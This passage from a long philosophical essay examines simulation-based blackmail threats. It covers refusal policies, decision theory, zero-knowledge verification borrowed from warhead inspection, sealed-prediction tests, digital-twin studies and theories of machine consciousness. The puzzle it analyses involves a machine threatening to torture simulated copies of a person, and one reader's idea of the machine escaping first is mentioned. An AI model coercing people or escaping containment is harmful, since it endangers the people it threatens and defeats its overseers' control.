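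A target who ignored every conditional proposal would also miss good deals. In the 2010 discussion, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed ignoring all blackmail but responding to offers of trades that leave both sides better off. He thought this was obviously right but wasn't sure how to derive it.

The difficulty is choosing the baseline that both sides should be better off than. One participant suggested using what would happen if neither side tried to influence the other. That fits the Philosophy Defense Force, which had no use for Dup except to pressure Dr. Evil. Another participant saw no reason to make this particular hypothetical the baseline. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* explores defining the baseline by how much each party spends on influencing the other, but doesn't arrive at a clear definition.

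Motive seems to matter too, and a proof that the program ran doesn't show why anyone ran it. Suppose a threatener is already torturing copies and offers to stop if the target meets a demand. One suggestion from the discussion is that the target should refuse if the torture began as a means of extortion, but could accept if the threatener simply enjoys it, because stopping is then a real concession. But a threatener who foresaw this rule could have made themselves enjoy the torture so that the target would accept.

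A threatener might also try to make the threat look like a force of nature. Anyone would step out of the way of a rolling boulder, since its path doesn't depend on how people will react. Someone who builds an automatic torture machine and walks away has also created a danger that can't be deterred. If the target gives in for that reason, the builder has benefited from making the machine impossible to deter, so a refusal policy has to cover such machines too. The target then needs to know where the machine came from, which the threatener has good reason to hide.

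### Where refusal stops working

A target may learn that the proof is valid without opening it, perhaps because a friend checked a public copy and told them, and then not looking no longer protects them. Anyone who would refuse to comply even after learning this never needed the protection and could have read the proof from the start. Not looking is therefore mainly useful to people who doubt that they could still refuse once they knew. It also has little value for a target who gives great weight to the number of copies and is already nearly certain, from the letter alone, of being one.

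#### Threateners who commit first

The threatener may have bound themselves before the target adopted any policy. Some participants in the 2010 discussion concluded that whoever makes their commitment known first has the advantage. But if a commitment to refuse deters every threat, the target loses nothing by making it. A threatener committed to threatening everyone loses 3 units on each person who refuses, and needs enough others to comply to cover the loss.

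Timing may also matter less than which side understands the other better. *What's to stop the Countess from having precommitted to never respond to blackmail?* discusses a baron who blackmails a countess over an affair. One participant asks whether the winner is simply the side that can model the other more deeply and then commit to a course of action. If so, a threatener who can simulate the target has an advantage over a target who can't simulate the threatener. But this advantage is of little use if the simulation shows the target refusing every time. The countess could also threaten the baron, for example by saying she will shoot him if he reveals the affair.

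*Boomerang* describes a protocol meant to prevent some of these races. Commitments don't take effect until a compulsory delay has passed, and each party then decides whether to make its commitment binding or withdraw it, taking the others' earlier decisions into account. This could help two parties who both fear a disastrous clash, but a threatener who expects to win the race has no reason to adopt it.

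#### After the letter arrives

A causal decision theorist judges an action only by its effects. Once the letter has arrived, refusing can't undo the threatener's decision to write it, so the target should compare the cost of paying with the expected harm of refusing. Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a case in which a would-be blackmailer has discovered a man's indiscretion. The man could expose her, but then his own secret would come out too. The traditional lesson is that it can be better to be irrational, because a blackmailer would avoid a man known to prefer mutual ruin to paying.

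Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject that lesson. Under their functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were deciding what its decision procedure outputs everywhere the procedure runs, including in the threatener's model of the agent. A target can then have reason to refuse even after the letter arrives, because the same reasoning in the model would have made the threat unprofitable. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* reports that critics find some of the theory's other recommendations so implausible that they reject it outright. The paper proposes treating such theories as accounts of commitment.

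The dispute matters less for a target who prepares early enough. Setting up a mail filter today that deletes such letters, or asking a friend to block access to one's money, can change what a future threatener expects, so a causal theorist can recommend both. The two theories disagree about someone who made no preparations and is already holding the letter.

#### Bluffs that the target could have exposed

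Looking at the proof is clearly worthwhile for a target who would otherwise pay everyone, though it saves nothing for one who never pays. If half of all letters are bluffs with invalid proofs, and the proofs are easy to check, a target who would otherwise pay everyone can halve what they pay by paying only when the proof is valid.

A missing proof can also be informative. Economists have shown that when people can prove what they know at no cost, others often treat silence as bad news, and everyone ends up behaving as if all the facts were known. If proofs were free, a target could usually dismiss a letter without one as a bluff. But proofs are still expensive, so an honest threatener might also leave one out.

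A target might ask a friend to open the proof and report only if it is invalid, but the friend's silence would then reveal that the proof is valid. The friend could instead pass the result to the police and tell the target nothing either way. The target would then have to decide without knowing whether the threat was a bluff.

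## Whether the program is a faithful model of the target

A proof about a committed program would be just as valid if the hidden starting data described a stranger or someone the threatener made up, so evidence that the program models a particular person has to come from outside the proof. Physicists working on nuclear disarmament have faced nearly the same problem.

### Matching a warhead to a template

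Suppose a country has agreed to dismantle some warheads, and an inspector wants to confirm that a container holds a real one. The design is secret, so the inspector can't look inside. They could check a few agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but a country that knows the thresholds also knows what a fake would need to pass. Or they could compare the object with a template, a warhead already known to be genuine.

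Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), use marbles to explain how to compare two things without revealing either. Alice wants to convince Bob that her two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in each bucket. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both. If the totals agree, the bags almost certainly held equal numbers, but the random marbles hide what the number was.

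For a warhead, neutrons take the place of the marbles. They pass through the object and leave an image on an array of detectors. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), which the three published in *Nature*, describes a version in which the host secretly loads two arrays with the negative of the template's image. The inspector then chooses at random which array to use on the template and which on the test item, as Glaser (2015) illustrates in slides. If both objects are genuine, the neutrons fill in the negatives and leave two blank pictures. A host with a dummy could load one array with the dummy's negative, but half the time the inspector would use that array on the template and expose the cheating. The host would get through five rounds only about 3% of the time.

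This comparison shows only that two objects match. If the template is itself a dummy, an identical dummy will pass every round. Glaser and colleagues state in an endnote that the template "has been previously confirmed to be authentic". A later paper, *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), acknowledges that every measurement depends on the template being authentic. It leaves open the problem of confirming this, because a full solution would require classified knowledge of who has had custody of the weapons.

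The usual suggestion is an unannounced visit to a launch site, where the inspector picks a warhead at random from the missiles on active duty. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) also relies on this kind of "situational context". The method is convincing because a country that depends on its missiles for deterrence would weaken that deterrence by filling them with dummies to deceive an inspector. Someone then has to keep track of the template between inspections, which Sandia National Laboratories (2015) identified as a difficulty with the 2014 protocol.

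### Where a template of a person could come from

A threatener could use the same kind of mathematics to prove that a million copies all match one reference model without revealing the model. The target would still need a reason to think the reference is a model of them. The nearest equivalent to a missile on active duty would be a record made for another purpose, before anyone had a motive to fake it.

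A hospital scan might qualify. If the hospital signs a hash of the scan, the threatener can prove in zero knowledge that the committed starting data came from that scan by a published procedure. The target then has to trust the hospital and the procedure. Today the procedure would be the weak point. An ordinary MRI scan divides the brain into cubes about a millimeter across, each containing tens of thousands of neurons, so most of the simulated person would have to be made up. Better scanners may still face a limit. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that quantum mechanics forbids a perfect copy of a quantum state. This matters only if thought depends on detail that fine, and nobody knows whether it does.

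Signed recordings from a camera or headset would show that a particular device had recorded something. But a threatener who owns the device can tamper with it, as they can with attested chips, or point it at a screen. A recording is also weak evidence that the threatener built a good model from it.

The target can test the program without an outside witness by asking about something they never told anyone. A correct answer would rule out a model built from public records alone, but the threatener might have read the target's old diary. Each memory works only once, because the threatener knows it afterwards.

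Unlike a weapons inspector, who never gets to open the warhead, the target can observe themselves all day and compare what they do with what the program predicts.

### Sealed predictions

The best evidence of likeness that a threatener could offer is probably a series of sealed predictions:

1. The threatener commits to the program and its starting data.
2. The target sends a list of, say, twenty choices they are about to make, each between two options.
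3. The threatener runs the program on the list and commits to its predictions.
4. The target makes the choices and publishes them.
5. The threatener opens the predictions and proves that the committed program produced them from the target's list.

Because the predictions are sealed, the target can't contradict them on purpose and the threatener can't edit them. The proof at the end stops the threatener from passing off a shrewd psychologist's guesses as the program's output.

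Suppose 18 of the 20 predictions are right. A model that is right 90% of the time produces this exact sequence of hits and misses with probability 0.9^18 × 0.1^2, or about 0.0015. Coin-flipping produces it with probability 0.5^20, or about one in a million. The result favors a 90%-accurate model over coin-flipping by about 1,570 to 1.

A bluffer could do better than flipping coins by using a statistical profile, which might be right 80% of the time from the target's age, purchases and habits alone. The profile would produce the same sequence of 18 hits and 2 misses with probability 0.8^18 × 0.2^2, or about 0.0007, so the result favors the 90% model over the profile by only about 2 to 1. Each hit multiplies the odds in favor of the model by 9/8, and each miss halves them. At the same hit rate, it takes 200 choices to reach about 1,500 to 1. If the target initially thought the threatener was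 a thousand times as likely to have a profile as a detailed model, the profile would still be about 480 times as likely after twenty choices.

Even the comparison with coin-flipping assumes that the threatener isn't running the same test on other people. Guessing at random gets at least 18 out of 20 right about once in 5,000 attempts. A threatener could send random predictions to 5,000 people and then threaten only the one or so for whom at least 18 came true. The proof wouldn't expose this, because it would be just as valid for a program that guesses at random.

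#### Targets who randomize

If a target flips a real coin for every choice, no one can predict those choices correctly more than half the time on average. The test then can't show whether copies exist, because even a perfect copy would flip a simulated coin and match the target only half the time.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes a milder case in which half of a group choose the first option with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the halves apart will be right 80% of the time without foreseeing how anyone's randomizing turns out. Aaronson remarked in a comment on *Dude, it's like you read my mind* that a predictor only needs to calculate the probabilities. A threatener could therefore seal probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. If the target chooses one option 70% of the time, it typically takes about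 56 choices to get hundred-to-one evidence for a model that predicts 70% over one that predicts 50%.

Neal also mentions randomizing in your head, for instance by basing a choice on whether the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You don't know the answer until you work it out, but a sufficiently detailed simulation of you would get the same one. The target could therefore make the test much sharper by tying each choice to an odd-or-even fact from memory, such as the number of letters in a childhood neighbor's surname. A profile of the target's habits would be right half the time, while a copy with the target's memories would be right almost always. Twenty correct predictions out of twenty would favor the copy by up to a million to one. However, a secret archive of facts about the target's childhood would do equally well, so the target would have to use memories that nobody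 ever recorded.

### How well current systems predict individuals

Nobody can yet simulate a person's brain. The closest systems in use are "digital twins", language models that receive information about a person and answer questions as that person would.

The best-known study is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the researchers then tested whether a model could use each interview to predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. In the 2024 version, the model reproduced those answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. In the current version, which uses a newer model and adds survey answers to the interviews, the figure is about 92%.

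Later studies tested how much of this kind of accuracy is specific to the individual. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions, then put the people and their twins through 19 new studies. It scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer came to the person's on each scale, with 1 for a perfect match. *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran something close to a sealed-prediction test. Eighty people traded shares with pretend money at real prices, and after each day's close, language models predicted what each person would do the next day.

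| Study | What the model predicted | Best result with full information | A simpler method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Park and colleagues | Answers to an attitude survey | 72.8% | 59.3%, by giving everyone the most common answer |
| Peng and colleagues | 164 outcomes in new studies | 0.748 | 0.746, by telling the model only the person's demographics |
| He and colleagues | Whether a person would trade the next day | 79.2% | 79.8%, by assuming that recent activity continues |

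The 80% profile in the example above is therefore realistic, and for traders a single rule comes close, since always predicting "no trade" was right 75% of the time. On days when people did trade, the best model was right 42% of the time about whether they would buy, sell or do both, while always predicting "both" was right 41% of the time.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, show how a person's simulated twin can score well while capturing little that is specific to that person. In four datasets, predicting that everyone would give the average answer to each question was more accurate than using the language model. The researchers then examined how each person's answers differed from the average, using a dataset in which the same people had answered the same questions twice. Most of that difference was stable, and most of the stable part was specific to the question, such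 as a dislike of cilantro. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Training two of the models further on human answers made them worse at recovering it.

Park and colleagues' simulations did much better than guessing the most common answer, which seems to conflict with this. That is probably partly because the interviews directly contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. In five economic games played for real money, where the interviews contained less relevant information, the simulations did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. A target who runs a sealed test should therefore ask about things unrelated to anything on record.

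People's inconsistency also limits what such a test can show. Park and colleagues found that participants repeated only 79.5% of their own survey answers after two weeks. A perfect copy of the target made two weeks ago might match the target's current answers no more often than that, and would then look no more accurate than a good profile.

### How much a short conversation gives away

When Armstrong published his puzzle in 2010, one reader objected that the machine's only link to the outside world was a text terminal, which seemed to provide far too little information to reconstruct the person typing.

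Rough arithmetic supports the objection. Someone who types for an hour might produce 2,400 words, which carry perhaps 14,000 bits of information by standard estimates for English. A human brain has on the order of a hundred trillion synapses, so even one bit per synapse would be several billion times as much. This exaggerates the gap because much of the brain's wiring follows a plan that all humans share. Still, identifying a person takes far less information than reconstructing one, though the two are easily confused. About 33 bits are enough to single out anyone alive, but they contain almost nothing about what that person remembers.

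Experiments also suggest that giving a model more of a person's words soon stops helping. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four older models people's Facebook posts and asked the models to answer a personality questionnaire as those people. Longer samples of posts did not consistently reduce the error.

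What people say can also mislead. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, had language models predict the choices of 42 people in a repeated game much like the Prisoner's Dilemma. The players could talk to their opponent, an AI agent, before each round. Past choices predicted the next one fairly well, and adding the conversation did not detectably improve the predictions. In rounds where players broke their word, adding it cut the models' accuracy from 65% to 17%. If a target lies to the threatener about what they will do, the copies could do what the target said instead of what the target would do.

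A threatener may have much more data about you than the conversation. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that companies already collect suitable data through loyalty programs and repeated surveys. Such records also contain more information than language models currently extract. Ahn and colleagues found that, using the same background records, a simple statistical method explained two to three times as much of people's departures from the average as the language model did, though the method could also learn from other participants' answers to the same questions. Even so, in the dataset with repeated answers, it explained only about a quarter of the stable part of those departures.

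Another reader of the puzzle suggested that the machine could escape first and build accurate copies later. This is a different threat, about copies that don't exist yet, so no proof about a program that has already run can support it.

### Predicting a person without containing one

A program has behavioral fidelity if it does what the target would do. It has structural fidelity if it produces that behavior in the same way, through states that correspond to the target's own. Sealed predictions test behavioral fidelity directly, but structural fidelity can only be inferred from the results.

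The debate over Newcomb's problem includes an example of accurate prediction without simulation. In the problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if they expect you to take that box alone, and leaves a thousand dollars in an open box beside it. Neal discusses a story in which the predictor is right 99% of the time and asks one contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and such students nearly always take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the closed box empty without reproducing any of her thinking.

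Neal argues that sorting people into categories like this can give moderate accuracy, but that only a simulation of the person's thoughts could make a predictor almost perfect. In an earlier paper, *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, he treated simulation as the only plausible way to predict accurately at all. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson likewise argues that anyone who can reliably solve the prediction problem, which he calls "you-complete", must have a simulation detailed enough to count as another copy of you.

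If they are right, a long and nearly perfect record on difficult choices would also be evidence of structural fidelity. The evidence would be indirect, since it relies on nobody having found another way to achieve such a record. A record of 80% or 90% would be much weaker evidence. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) likewise points out that correctly predicting an investor's decision doesn't show that the model relied on the information the investor used. When He and colleagues asked their traders to rate a model's explanations from 1 to 5, the average was 3.40 for matching their general strategy but 2.43 for matching their reasons for the particular decision.

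Publishing the simulation code would not prove that the program is a faithful model of the target. The starting data would still be hidden, and it could describe a network that the threatener had trained to give the target's answers but that did not resemble the target's brain.

Self-locating doubt requires structural fidelity, at least in whatever respects affect experience, because Indifference covers only individuals whose states feel exactly alike. Accurate prediction isn't enough. The rule that traders carry on as before is right about 80% of the time, but nobody needs to wonder whether they are that rule. Accurate prediction isn't strictly necessary either. A copy could be in exactly the target's state on reading the letter, then diverge from the target within minutes because of random noise and fail every later test. The target might still have been that copy, though this leaves open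 whether such a copy would feel anything.

A copy built from patchy records is a harder case. The threatener would have had to invent childhood memories to fill the gaps, and the copy would presumably trust them as firmly as you trust yours. So remembering a childhood doesn't prove that you are the original. But Indifference doesn't require you to split your credence with such a copy, because the copy's state differs from yours. Arguably you can then keep trusting your memories by default, as Elga thinks people may when they consider whether they are brains in vats.

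## Whether a verified run contains a conscious subject

Even if a model of the target is perfect, the target could be the simulated person only if running the model produces experiences. In principle, a proof could cover this too. A proof system can certify any property of a program or its trace that someone can write as a formal predicate, meaning a true-or-false test that a computer can carry out. The prover turns the test into further equations and proves them along with the rest. If philosophers had agreed on a predicate for consciousness, the threatener could prove in zero knowledge that the simulation satisfies it.

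Researchers haven't agreed on a test for consciousness, or even on what sort of facts it should check. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) sort the main theories by how finely one has to describe a system to tell whether it is conscious. The five levels are outward behavior, the computation behind it, the physical causal structure of the parts, the living organism, and the organism together with its environment. They estimate the probability that a system is conscious for each level, then average the five estimates, weighting each by how likely that level is to be the one that matters.

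A proof about a program can cover at most the first two levels. Suppose it fully convinces a target that the simulation has whatever consciousness requires at those levels, and the target gives it a 5% chance of meeting the requirements at each of the other three. If the target weights all the levels equally and ignores the links between them in the full model, the probability that the simulation is conscious is 43%. It rises to 90.5% if the first two levels get 90% of the weight, and falls to 14.5% if they get 10%. Chandaria and colleagues' illustrative assessments of current language models also vary, from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they set the weights and read the evidence.

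### Computation, wiring and living tissue

Computational functionalists hold that consciousness consists in carrying out the right computation, whatever the material. If that is right, the target doesn't need a complete theory of consciousness to establish that the program is conscious. The target knows that they are conscious, so a proof that the program shares their organization would be enough. But sealed predictions give only indirect evidence of this structural fidelity.

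Without that comparison, a target could look for more general signs. Butlin, Long and colleagues drew up a list of indicators from leading scientific theories in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and developed the approach further in a 2025 paper. Simon and Long, two members of the group, argue in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (2023) that such indicators make a rigorous assessment possible. One of the theories, global workspace theory, ties consciousness to a shared workspace that can hold only a little information at a time. Many specialized modules compete to put information into it, and whatever enters goes out to all of them.

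These features are easy to write as predicates. The workspace must hold fewer numbers than the modules produce, and each module's next input must include the workspace's contents. But a program of a few dozen lines, with ten modules that add numbers and one slot they all read, could satisfy both predicates, and hardly anyone would think it conscious. Ruling it out requires deciding how much more of the human version is essential, a question Chandaria and colleagues call the Specificity Problem.

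A threatener who knows the list of indicators can also build a program to satisfy it. *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad's 2025 survey of 67 experts, records as one consideration that satisfying the main indicators does not seem particularly hard. The indicators were meant to raise or lower the probability that a system is conscious. Chandaria and colleagues note that both the 2023 report and the 2025 paper on the indicators assume computational functionalism.

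#### What it means to have the same organization

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) try to say exactly what a simulation must share with a brain. Their example is a machine that stores two bits, x and y, and receives an input bit at each step. The new x is the old y. The new y is 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input is 1, and otherwise 0. The machine outputs x. If both bits start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1, the stored pairs are 00, 01, 10, 00.

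Engineers could reproduce this output in several ways:

| Machine | Output | What happens if someone changes y inside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two registers, rewritten at every step | Correct for every input | The later steps change as in the original |
| An unfolded circuit, with separate parts for each step | Correct up to a fixed number of steps | No single part plays the role of y throughout |
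| A lookup table of outputs | Correct for every input | No part corresponds to y |
| A recording of one run's outputs | Correct for one series of inputs | No part corresponds to y |

Kanai and Ma argue that only the first machine has the original's organization, because its own parts respond to interference as the original's would. They then prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organization, any system with that organization is conscious in the same way, even if people call it a simulation. They acknowledge that this theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions. It is useful because it forces a skeptic to say what a given simulation lacks.

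A cryptographic proof can't distinguish the first machine from the second. The prover's equations treat x and y at each step as separate quantities, and both machines produce the same values for all of them. A replayed log would also pass if it included y as well as x. The target could demand further runs with a change of their choosing, such as setting y to 1 at the second step. Passing these would show that the threatener has more than a recording, but the unfolded circuit could still pass.

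Since no real copy matches a brain exactly, Kanai and Ma add an approximate version: if two organizations differ by less than ε, the experiences differ by less than Lε, where L measures how sensitive experience is to small changes in organization. Someone who had defined the distance between organizations could perhaps prove a bound on ε. But nobody knows L, or whether it is finite. If it is very large, even rounding the simulated brain's values to whole numbers for the proof could matter.

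#### Theories on which the program is not enough

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, locates consciousness in a system's physical causal structure. Its measure, Φ, captures how much the parts as a whole constrain one another's past and future states. Because Φ is exactly defined, IIT comes closer than its rivals to supplying a predicate that a proof could check, though researchers can calculate Φ only for very small systems. The larger difficulty for a threatener is that Φ is a property of the hardware. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that even inactive elements affect it.

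*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three small systems that count coins in the same way but have different causal structures. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) extend the comparison to a simple stored-program computer simulating a small integrated system. The computer reproduced everything the system did, but *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes the computer's cause–effect structure as fundamentally different from the system's. Findlay and colleagues conclude that, according to IIT, a computer could simulate a person's behavior, and possibly their neurons, without replicating their experience. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that Tononi and Christof Koch deny consciousness even to a conventional computer running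 a flawless brain simulation.

If IIT is right, a genuine attestation report would weaken the threat, because it would show that the simulation is running on an ordinary processor. To persuade a believer in IIT, the threatener would have to build hardware wired like a brain and let somebody inspect the wiring.

Kanai and Ma question two assumptions behind this verdict. The first is that the analysis must use the computer's hardware elements as its units, even though combinations of those elements might better capture how the computer is organized. The second is IIT's rule that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail. If a system can be conscious at several levels, a simulated brain might have experiences even if the chips running it have a different causal structure. A proof or attestation report can't settle this disagreement.

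Biological naturalists, such as Seth in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, would deny that any digital run contains a conscious subject. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* summarizes their view as the claim that consciousness needs an organic, living substrate. Dr. Evil's duplicate could qualify, since the Force made him in a laboratory, but a proof about a program would not apply to him. Kanai and Ma reply that a biological naturalist has to identify what living tissue does for consciousness. If another material could do the same, the objection to computers fails.

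Even some functionalists might deny that a digital copy is conscious. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) argues that if at least one conscious organism can't be programmed, consciousness must be a "mortal computation" rather than an ordinary program. Geoffrey Hinton uses that term for a computation that is inseparable from the hardware carrying it out. The paper's inference is open to doubt, because a hard-wired adding circuit carries out an ordinary computation even though nobody can program it.

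Aaronson's *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* explores a view that poses an even bigger problem for the threatener. On this view, a conscious system must constantly amplify microscopic fluctuations into lasting, large-scale records, and it must lack a "clean digital abstraction layer", a description that outsiders can copy and use to predict the system apart from random noise. But a cryptographic proof needs such a description, because it concerns digital states that follow from one another by fixed rules. So if this view is right, proving the run would also show that it contains no conscious subject, unless the hardware did something relevant that the proof left out. Aaronson offers the view as speculation, and finds it attractive because it would resolve many puzzles at once.

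### What the experts expect

Most of the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey think digital minds are possible. Their median estimates, from February and March 2025, were 90% that a computer system could have subjective experience in principle and 73% that someone will eventually create one. They put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 20%, and by 2050 at 50%. They were most confident about brain simulations, but didn't expect them to come first:

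| Type of system | Chance that some such system could have experiences | Chance that the first digital mind will be of this type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain simulations | 88% | 15% |
| Machine-learning systems | 70% | 50% |
| Others, such as brain-inspired or quantum hardware | 85% | 10% |

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. They also cite a 2020 survey in which 36% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned toward functionalism about consciousness, the largest share for any view.

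In the earlier example, the target gave a faithful model a 20% chance of being conscious, so even a perfect proof of the run raised the probability that the copies exist to only 10%. Replacing the 20% with the experts' 88% would make it 44%. That is probably too high, because the experts were judging whether some brain simulation could be conscious, and a particular one might still lack whatever is needed.

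### Proving that nobody is there

It may be easier to show that a program is not a person than to show that it is one. In 2008 Yudkowsky worried that an advanced AI might model people in such detail that the models were themselves people, so he proposed a test he called a nonperson predicate. The test would return either "not a person" or "don't know". It could return "don't know" for any number of programs that are not people, but it must never return "not a person" for a person.

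A cautious test could find that neither a rule such as "traders carry on as before" nor a thermostat, which scores 0.00 in Chandaria and colleagues' model, is conscious. The test couldn't rely on behavior alone, because a simulated person could be conscious without showing any outward signs, like a patient with complete locked-in syndrome. A company that models its customers could use such a test to prove, without revealing its software, that its models are not people.

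A threatener has no use for this certificate, and the target can infer little from its absence, because many harmless programs wouldn't get one either. The target may be able to do a crude version of the check without help, since proofs commonly reveal an upper limit on the size of the computation. If the program stores only a few hundred bits, the target can ignore the threat. But the threatener can pad a small program with pointless steps, so a large computation doesn't prove that the run contains a conscious subject.

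A narrower test would be enough against a threat of torture. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Chandaria and colleagues cite, lists four conditions for suffering. The system must be conscious, have a model of itself that makes its states feel like its own, be capable of negative states, and be unable to recognize those states as mere representations. If Metzinger is right, certifying that the program fails any one of these conditions would show that it can't suffer. It would probably also show that the target isn't the copy, since a target who has ever been in pain presumably meets all four.

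### Minds that nobody can read

A zero-knowledge proof hides the simulated brain from the target, but the threatener's computer still holds it in readable form. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would hide the brain from the threatener too. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, as *Representation biases* (2025) notes, so an encrypted simulation of a person is only a thought experiment for now.

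Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, give a toy version of homomorphic encryption that is too simple to be secure. The key is a prime number. Adding a multiple of the key encrypts a bit, and taking the remainder after dividing by the key decrypts it. With 3 as the key, 10 and 16 are both encryptions of 1, while 6 and 15 are encryptions of 0. Multiplying 10 by 16 gives 160, which leaves a remainder of 1, the product of the two original bits. Any program can be built from additions, subtractions and multiplications like this, and the computer doesn't need the key to carry them out.

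Aaronson's former student Andy Drucker asked what would happen if someone encrypted a simulation of your brain in this way and hid the only key in another galaxy. To everyone nearby, the computer would seem to be shuffling random data. In his talk, Aaronson asked whether it would still be producing your consciousness.

#### An argument that the key doesn't matter

Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that it probably would. Assuming that secure homomorphic encryption is possible, the core of the argument has four steps:

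1. A digital computer running a suitable program, such as a brain emulation, can be conscious.
2. Encrypting the program makes no difference while the key is close at hand.
3. Moving the key one centimeter further away makes no difference, so moving it a light-year by such steps makes none either.
4. Destroying the key at that distance makes no difference, because a mind here can't depend on an unobservable event so far away.

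For the second step, Taylor imagines a company that encrypts its emulated workers so that they will do their jobs without experiencing anything. The company later decrypts their work, which might include papers about consciousness. It would be strange if nobody had experienced anything while writing them. Taylor compares the encryption to a virtual machine, an extra layer of software that few functionalists would expect to remove a mind.

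The last two steps are hard to reject, because otherwise a mind would vanish when somebody took a key away and return when they brought it back, although nothing in the computer had changed. People who think no digital computer can be conscious will reject the first step. For everyone else, the argument depends mostly on the second step, and the comparison with a virtual machine makes that step look easier to accept than it is. An engineer can find the simulated parts inside a virtual machine by examining its memory, but can't feasibly find them inside a securely encrypted one without the key.

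Kanai and Ma's criterion could support either side. If someone replaces a 6 with a 10 in the toy scheme, the rest of the run changes just as it would if they had flipped the bit in the original program. That suggests the encrypted machine has the right organization. But Kanai and Ma also require that the system itself, not an observer, determine which physical states count as the same computational state. In the toy scheme, only the key puts 10 and 16 in one group, separate from 6 and 15.

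Vanessa Kosoy rejects encrypted experience more directly, in a comment on Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*. The post describes Daniel Gottesman's case of Alice, who has encrypted emails but no key. She uploads her brain, encrypts the simulation, and has it read the emails from inside the encryption. On Kosoy's theory, a program is running only if the physical world would have been different had the program given different outputs, judged by what Alice knows. Alice can't connect her possible outputs to the scrambled data, so she should expect no experiences inside the encryption. The reliance on Alice's knowledge is perhaps the most doubtful part. Kosoy allows that the answer might change if Alice knew the key, so telling her one number could determine whether the computer contained a conscious subject.

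The encrypted mind in Gottesman's case would know things, such as the contents of the emails, that nobody could feasibly work out from a complete physical description of the present. From this kind of knowledge, Taylor infers that either minds go beyond what reality can efficiently determine, or reality has more computing power or more information than physics describes. Taylor favors the last two options, which would make strict physicalism false. A reader, J Bostock, found the first option more natural, because he saw no reason why someone who knows a brain's physical state should be able to compute its contents efficiently. A target doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the threat depends only on the four steps.

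Readers who discussed Aaronson's talk in *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* suggested two other answers. One imagined two encrypted workers with the same design. The key to one of them gets wet and stops working. The owner can no longer prove that this worker is conscious, but has no reason to think it stopped being conscious. Another reader proposed that an encrypted mind is conscious but counts for exponentially less as its key gets longer. With a 128-bit key, a million encrypted copies would together count for about 3 × 10^-33 of an ordinary person, and the threat would disappear. But this makes a person's importance depend on the length of a key that has no effect on what they think or feel.

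#### An argument from ambiguous encryption

Wegloop and Vach use encryption to argue that no computer can simulate anyone's experience. They first assume that a program that behaves exactly like a person has the same experiences as that person. They then choose two inputs that would give the person very different experiences, such as a video of someone asking for their name and a video of a cat playing with yarn.

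A single encrypted file can contain both videos. In the toy scheme, 10 decrypts to 1 with key 3 and to 0 with key 5, while 6 does the reverse. With either key, 15 decrypts to 0 and 16 decrypts to 1. These four numbers cover every pair of bits, so someone can prepare a file that decrypts to one video with the first key and to the other with the second. The computer runs the encrypted simulation once. The output is the person's response to the question when decrypted with the first key, and their response to the cat when decrypted with the second. If the experience depends only on the encrypted run, the same run must produce one experience and also a quite different one, which is a contradiction.

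Wegloop and Vach also consider whether the experience depends on how someone made the file. If it does, the same file could lead to different experiences depending on its history, so they conclude that nobody could reliably simulate a chosen experience.

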